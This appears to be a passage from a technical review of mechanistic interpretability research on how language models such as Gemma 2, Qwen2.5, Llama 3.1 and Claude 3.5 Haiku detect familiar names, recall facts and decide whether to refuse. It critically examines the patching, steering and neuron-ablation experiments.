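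In another experiment, Huang and colleagues replaced activations at one prompt position at a time with activations from random text. Many memorised tokens stayed the same, and the researchers conclude that ordinary language modelling supplies these tokens. A closing bracket, for example, depends on the opening one. But a token can also stay the same because several positions hold the same cue, so the experiment may underestimate how much the model relies on the prompt.

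*Reason to Rote* compares one model before and after memorisation. A four-layer transformer learned four-digit addition from a training set in which 5% of the answers were wrong. It first gave the correct sums for those examples and only later memorised the wrong answers. Copying MLP activations from the earlier checkpoint into the final model, on the same input, greatly weakened the memorised answers but had little effect on new sums. For 3536 + 4028, the model memorised 6108 instead of 7564, and the activation of the most influential neuron fell from 2.07 to 0.18 during memorisation.

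Comparing two models, or two checkpoints, removes the difference in wording but does not separate familiarity from content, because a model acquires both when it memorises a text. The paper's separate search for a memorisation circuit patched between two memorised examples. A general familiarity signal would have the same value in both runs, so the search could find only components that carry content.

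## Known and unknown names in Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5

Names help separate familiarity from content, because a model can treat a name as familiar and still lack the fact needed to answer a question about it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues compared known and unknown names of basketball players, films, cities and songs in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). A name such as "Michael Jordan" has at least two tokens, so the model has to combine them, as it does for "Social Security".

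### Labels that depend on recall

Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 names from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had the model complete statements about their attributes, such as a film's director. They labelled a name known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the names in between.

This criterion differs from the counts that identify familiar word pairs. A player whose name occurs in thousands of match reports still counts as unknown if the model gets his birthplace, birth date and teams wrong. Guessing can also make an unfamiliar name count as known, as the paper acknowledges, and this happens more often when there are more questions. The dataset has three attributes for players and six for films. A model that knew nothing and guessed each attribute correctly one time in ten would still get two or more right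 for 2.8% of players and 11.4% of films.

### Features for known and unknown names

To find what distinguishes the two groups, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which approximate the residual stream x as a sum of fixed directions:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j, aⱼ is the feature's activation on this input, and b is a constant. An autoencoder has thousands of features, but only a few are active on any one token.

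They scored each feature at the last token of the name:

separation score = share of known names on which it fires − share of unknown names on which it fires

A feature that fires on 80% of known players and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75. They reversed the subtraction for unknown-name features. To find general features, they ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name and excluded any that fire on more than 2% of ordinary tokens. The scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. In Gemma 2 2B, the best known-name feature was in layer 13 and the best unknown-name feature was in layer 15.

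Some of their examples closely resemble "Social Security" and "Hot Security". The known-name feature fires on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-name feature fires on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Each unknown name ends in the same word as its known counterpart, so the features must respond to something that attention brought from earlier tokens. But these are selected examples, and in the full dataset the known and unknown names contain different words, so some of the separation could come from rare spellings. Recombining first names and surnames, as the Google DeepMind researchers did with athletes, would control for this.

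A further test used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

| Share of new songs on which it fires | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Known-name feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but for at least 41% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, neither feature fired. So when the unknown-name feature doesn't fire, the name may still be unknown to the model.

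Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether the features respond to how predictable the last token was, since "Men" is easier to predict after "12 Angry" than after "20 Angry". On web text, they found almost no correlation between the features' activations and the probability of the current token. In Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.067 for the known-name feature and zero for the unknown-name feature.

The figure for the known-name feature is less reassuring than it looks, because a feature that fires on 0.6% of tokens can't correlate strongly with a quantity that varies over all of them. If the feature is simply on or off, the correlation is

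r = d × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of tokens on which it fires and d is the difference in average probability between those tokens and the rest, in standard deviations. With p = 0.006 and r = 0.067, d is about 0.87. The known-name feature would then fire on tokens that are considerably more predictable than average. Comparing known and unknown names whose last tokens are equally predictable would be a better test.

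### Patching moves the answer too

To see how the model recalls facts about a name, the researchers patched activations from prompts with a known name into prompts with an unknown one (denoising). In their example, the model predicts "Lakers" for the known player's team and "Warriors" for the unknown player's. The metric is the logit of "Lakers" minus the logit of "Warriors", and the reported score is

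patched metric / familiar metric

The reported score differs from the recovered fraction because it does not subtract the novel run's metric. In an invented example, the metric is 6 in the familiar run, −2 in the novel run and 2 after a patch. The recovered fraction is (2 + 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.50, but the reported score is 2 / 6 = 0.33. A component with no effect would have a recovered fraction of 0 and a reported score of −0.33.

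The results matched earlier findings on factual recall in other models. Early attention heads combine the parts of the name at its last token. Later heads then move its attributes to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. The pattern was similar across types of name and in both sizes of Gemma 2.

However, this experiment can't separate familiarity from content. A donor run on a Lakers player contains the answer, or information that later layers can use to compute it. Patching in that information could make "Lakers" more likely even if the patch carries no signal that the player is known. The metric could also miss such a signal, because familiarity alone doesn't make the Lakers a more likely answer than the Warriors.

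### Heads that behave like users

The outputs of two later heads in Gemma 2 2B, L18H5 (layer 18, head 5) and L20H3, promote attributes of the name. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, L18H5 promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, and L20H3 promotes "NBA" and "basketball". For the German town of Detmold, both promote words connected with Germany.

From the end of the prompt, both heads attend more to the last token of a known name than to that of an unknown one. This would make them users of a familiarity signal if the signal changes their attention. To test this, Ferrando and colleagues steered the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream at the last token of the name:

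new x = x + αd

Adding the unknown-name direction reduced the heads' attention to known names, and adding the known-name direction increased their attention to unknown names.

The added direction can act through the key vector at the name. Ignoring layer normalisation, it changes the attention score by a fixed amount. For example, if a head gives the name a weight of 0.60 and the score falls by 2, the weight falls to about 0.17. Less information about the name then reaches the end of the prompt, even if that information is intact at the name.

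The researchers also compared the average change in attention across later heads caused by the name feature with the change caused by ten random autoencoder features. The table shows how many comparisons found a significantly larger effect for the name feature in the expected direction.

| Model | Known-name feature raises attention | Unknown-name feature lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
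| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the second-best unknown-name feature passed nine of the ten comparisons, so the weak result may come from the choice of feature.

This is good evidence that the heads respond to the directions, but the effect could be indirect, passing through other components between layers 15 and 18. Path patching into the keys of L18H5 would test for a direct connection and could also address the problem of content. The experimenter would copy only the keys at the name from a known player's run into an unknown player's run, leaving the values in place. If attention rose, something in the keys would be making the head attend, while the attributes it moves would still come from the unknown player. The donor runs should include players from several teams, because keys can also contain content.

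### Steering towards answers and refusals

Steering helps with the confound because it uses the same direction for every name. The known-name direction doesn't contain any particular player's birthplace, so adding it can't supply the right answer. If adding it changes the model's behaviour, the cause must be more general than the facts about one player.

The chat version of Gemma 2 2B normally declines to answer questions about Wilson Brown, an invented player. Adding the known-name direction caused it to make up an answer. The direction changed whether the model answered but not what it knew, whereas patching from a real player would change both.

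The average effect was much smaller than in that example. On 100 questions about unknown names, the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and did not reduce them in Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-name direction had a far larger effect, raising refusals in Gemma 2 2B to almost 100% for all four types of name. Altering the weights so that no component could write along this direction sharply reduced refusals. The effects in the two larger models had the same sign but were weaker.

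These features influence the chat model even though the autoencoders came from the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline such questions. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the later training reused an existing mechanism.

The large effect on refusals doesn't show that a signal at the name would affect the answer by itself, for two reasons. The added steering vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector, so it outweighed everything the model had computed at that position. The researchers also added it to the tokens that mark the end of the user's question, not just to the name.

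In an older Gemma chat model, the researchers found a feature at the end of the question that predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. It activates on text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. A strong intervention at these tokens might therefore affect uncertainty in general rather than familiarity with a name.

In another experiment, the researchers steered only at the name. They asked the model whether it was sure it knew a person or work, and measured the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". The unknown-name direction lowered this difference for known names, and the known-name direction raised it slightly for unknown ones. Before any steering, the model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names, so the logit difference is more informative here than the answer.

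To control for the size of the intervention, Ferrando and colleagues used random autoencoder features for refusals and the yes-or-no question, and also a random vector of equal length for attention. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) applied this kind of control to refusals in Polish. Steering along a familiarity direction could make the model refuse or fluently invent biographies. The share of unknown names it answered coherently rose from 0.27 to 1.00. Random directions of equal length never produced a refusal, and at the strengths where the familiarity direction always did, they turned all of the output into nonsense. So not every large disturbance makes the model refuse, but the control doesn't show that the model's own, much smaller signal has the same effect as steering.

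### Features at their natural values

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this with the same two features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They paired each question about an unknown name with a matched question about a known one and swapped the feature's value between the two runs, so that it always stayed within its natural range. They measured abstention, which includes refusing, expressing uncertainty and rejecting the question's premise.

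They use "installation" for copying the unknown name's value into the known-name run, and "removal" for copying in the opposite direction. In the terms used for word pairs, installation is noising and removal is denoising. They divide each effect by the natural difference in abstention rate between unknown and known names. For example, if the model abstains on 70% of unknown names and 10% of known ones, the difference is 60 percentage points. If installation raises the known-name rate to 13%, the feature reproduces 3 / 60 = 5% of that difference.

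Che and Li reproduced the strong steering effect, but exchanging natural values of either feature transferred only a small fraction of the difference. Abstention increased only when they pushed the unknown-name feature beyond its natural range. The same tests detected an effect for a separate direction that controls refusals of instructions, so the method can detect such effects.

Another experiment compares two prompts about the same person or thing, one with its common name and one with a rare alias. The model's weights store the same facts for either name, but the model answers more accurately when given the common name. Patching the known-name feature's value from the common-name prompt into the alias prompt did not restore this accuracy. Either the alias prompt lacks more than a sign of familiarity, or this feature isn't the sign the model uses.

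A single autoencoder feature may capture only part of a signal, so Che and Li also tested a direction defined by the difference between the average activations on known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing this direction's natural values had a strong effect and removing them a weak one. In Gemma 2 2B, installing them had a weak effect and removing them a stronger one. The Gemma result fits an AND gate, in which abstention needs several signals at once. The Llama result looks like an OR gate, in which another signal can replace the one removed.

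In a third test, Che and Li disrupted an earlier part of the model and then restored only the direction. This had little effect in either Gemma or Llama. That is the expected result if Gemma uses an AND gate, but it complicates the OR gate account of Llama, because restoring one input to a simple OR gate should bring back most of the behaviour.

Steering with a general feature rules out the possibility that a patch worked by copying in the answer, and it shows that later computation can respond to a direction shared by many names. But the experiments at natural values suggest that these two features contribute little to the model's ordinary decisions to abstain.

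### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a circuit that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model, refuse by default. They used attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each active feature contributes to other features and to the output. A group of "can't answer" features receives input from features that are active in almost any conversation. When a question contains an unfamiliar name, features that respond to such names add to the tendency to refuse.

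When the model is asked what sport Michael Jordan plays, features specific to him activate more general features for known names and known answers. These general features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". An invented name, Michael Batkin, does not activate the suppressing features, so the model refuses to answer.

The researchers tested the circuit by changing the features. Activating the known-name features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. In the Jordan prompt, suppressing the known-answer features sometimes led to uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical", but activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to cause a refusal. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' ordinary activations, as they did in Gemma. The researchers concluded they had found only part of the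 mechanism.

In this circuit, a name can count as unfamiliar by failing to activate anything that suppresses the default, so no detector for unfamiliar names is needed. The circuit also computes familiarity from content, since the features for Michael Jordan come before the general ones. Neuron 0.2946 in GPT-2 Small would work in the opposite order, with the general signal available in the first layer.

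When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually produced a refusal. For a less famous researcher, the known-answer features stayed off and the model declined to answer. The most natural explanation is that the model recognised Karpathy's name well enough to weaken the refusal but couldn't recall one of his papers.

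### Neurons for individual names

The Haiku circuit contains features for particular people as well as general features. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons this specific in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and called them entity cells. The idea comes from the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person.

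They took 200 popular names and titles and placed them in prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they recorded the activation of every MLP neuron and converted it to z, the number of standard deviations from that neuron's average on 399 general prompts. They then ranked the neurons by a stability score:

S = (mean of z)² / standard deviation of z

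The mean and standard deviation are across prompts about the same name. A neuron with a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 121, while one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 9 scores about 13. The neuron with the highest score became the candidate for that name, and for 99% of the names it was in layers 0 to 5.

The score has two weaknesses. Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per name, and among several hundred thousand neurons, some will have nearly equal activations on two prompts by chance. A neuron with a mean activation of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.005 would score 1,800. A neuron can also score highly by responding to names in general rather than to one name, so it is informative that different names usually led to different neurons.

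The exceptions suggest that some of these neurons respond mainly to the last word. "Japan" and "Empire of Japan" share a neuron, as do "Troy" and "Helen of Troy", and "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid". But "Mexico" and "New Mexico" have different neurons, so this can't be true of all of them. Different forms of a name can also share a top-ranked neuron, as with most variants of "Barack Obama", "FBI" and its full form, and "Paris" in several scripts. A neuron that responded only to a particular pair of tokens would not respond to these different forms. The interaction contrast on recombined names would show which neurons depend on the whole name.

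### Suppressing and activating one neuron

Yona and colleagues tested whether the model uses a candidate neuron by multiplying its activation by a number between 1 and −3. Multiplying the Barack Obama neuron's activation by −3 lowered the score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. An automated check found that 131 of the 200 neurons caused a substantial loss of recall specific to the matching name, without general damage to the output, when changed this way.

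This is evidence that the neurons can affect recall selectively. It is weaker evidence that recall depends on them, because multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 does more than switch it off. An activation of 5 becomes −15, so the neuron writes three times its usual contribution in the opposite direction. This could cancel information about Obama that other neurons supplied.

In the second experiment, Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They set the MLP activations at X in the neuron's layer to their average over many names. They then moved that one neuron's activation towards or beyond its value for the missing name, and checked whether the first token of the correct answer was among the model's five most likely tokens.

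With the actual name present, the model met this criterion on 109 of 262 questions about the names that passed the suppression check. The table shows how often it still met it on those 109 after the researchers replaced the name.

| Activation at X | Correct token in the top five |
|---|---|
| Average over many names | 1.8% |
| Average, plus the neuron for another name | 1.8% |
| Average, plus the neuron for the missing name | 63.3% |

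The difference between about 2 and 69 correct answers is much too large to be due to chance. The percentage is probably too high, because Yona and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 200 times the normal difference and kept the best one for each name. They acknowledge this and recommend repeating the test with a fixed strength.

### Content rather than a familiarity flag

Activating Obama's neuron helped the model with a question about Obama's wife, but activating Trump's neuron did not. Obama's neuron must therefore carry something about Obama in particular. If these neurons only signalled that the current name is familiar, activating either one should have helped equally.

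This resembles the earlier example, in which recalling a memorised paragraph requires both a familiarity signal g and a cue k specific to that paragraph. The average over many known names may already supply g, but on its own it almost never led to the right answer, which suggests that k was missing.

The control doesn't rule out a general signal elsewhere in the model, or a neuron that carries both kinds of information. The metric counts only correct answers, and a familiarity signal by itself can't produce the name of Obama's wife. To look for a general effect, the experimenter could activate Trump's neuron and measure whether the model becomes more likely to answer. The experimenter could also count how often the answer fits Trump, because content about him should make "Melania" more likely.

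### Weaker results in other models

Instruction training hardly changed the neurons in Qwen2.5-7B. The chat version had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 names, and 123 passed the suppression check. The results from other model families were much less consistent.

| Model | Neurons that pass suppression, out of 200 | Of these, names that pass activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
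| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The test in the last column allowed up to five neurons per name and required a substantial improvement over both activating no neurons and activating the wrong ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, 74 of the 75 successful names needed only one neuron.

OLMo's neurons passed the activation test at a similar rate to Qwen2.5's, but far fewer passed the suppression test, and suppressing the neuron for one name could also damage recall for another. In Qwen3-8B, from the same family as Qwen2.5, the candidate neurons were again mostly in early layers, but their causal effects were weaker. Yona and colleagues suggest that architecture or training data might explain the differences between models. Neurons that give access to everything about one person seem to exist only in some models and for some names.

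### Several routes to the same fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers that must process a name before the model can answer a factual prompt. They used 2,000 such prompts for each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. One prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German".

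They first froze the residual stream at the name. If the model still outputs "German" when the stream is frozen after layer 5, no later layer needs to process the name further. The earliest layer after which freezing preserved the answer was 4.6 on average in Llama, which has 32 layers, and 8.0 in Qwen3, which has 36.

They then searched for a minimal path, a set of layers from which none can be left out. Layers on the path process Merkel's activations and pass the result directly to the next layer on the path. The skipped layers receive activations from a run on another name with the same number of tokens, such as Bill Gates, so they can't supply information about Merkel. At each step, the search skips as many layers as it can while the model still answers "German".

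| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length, including the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average last layer of the alternative path | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Hochman and colleagues found the alternative paths by continuing the search past the layer where the ordinary computation finishes. In roughly a third of prompts in each model, joining the beginning of one path to the end of the other also gave the right answer.

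When later layers received the finished representation at the name but earlier layers received only the other name's activations, Llama failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen3 on 56%. In those cases, later tokens must also use information they read from the name in earlier layers. A patch at one layer would therefore miss part of the process.

The greedy search keeps the longest jump at each step without checking every combination of layers. It probably misses some paths, so the percentages for alternatives are lower bounds. Hochman and colleagues also caution that a path that works under intervention might not contribute to an ordinary run. The alternatives ended deeper on average when the skipped layers received the most recent result from the path instead of another name's activations. The average last layer moved from 13.9 to 17.7 in Llama and from 18.1 to 20.9 in Qwen3, while the average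 lengths hardly changed.

These results concern content, because a patch between Angela Merkel and Bill Gates swaps one well-known name for another. A general familiarity signal would be much the same in both runs, so it would not appear in the search.

The evidence for several routes doesn't directly contradict the experiments on Qwen2.5. One early neuron could start a computation that takes several layers, and single neurons rarely restored an answer in Llama 3.1 8B, where alternative paths are common. But that evidence makes the suppression result harder to interpret. If other neurons can supply the same information, switching off one of them may change little, while reversing and tripling its output could still prevent recall. Setting the 131 neurons to zero, or to their average activation over other names, would show how many of them the model needs.
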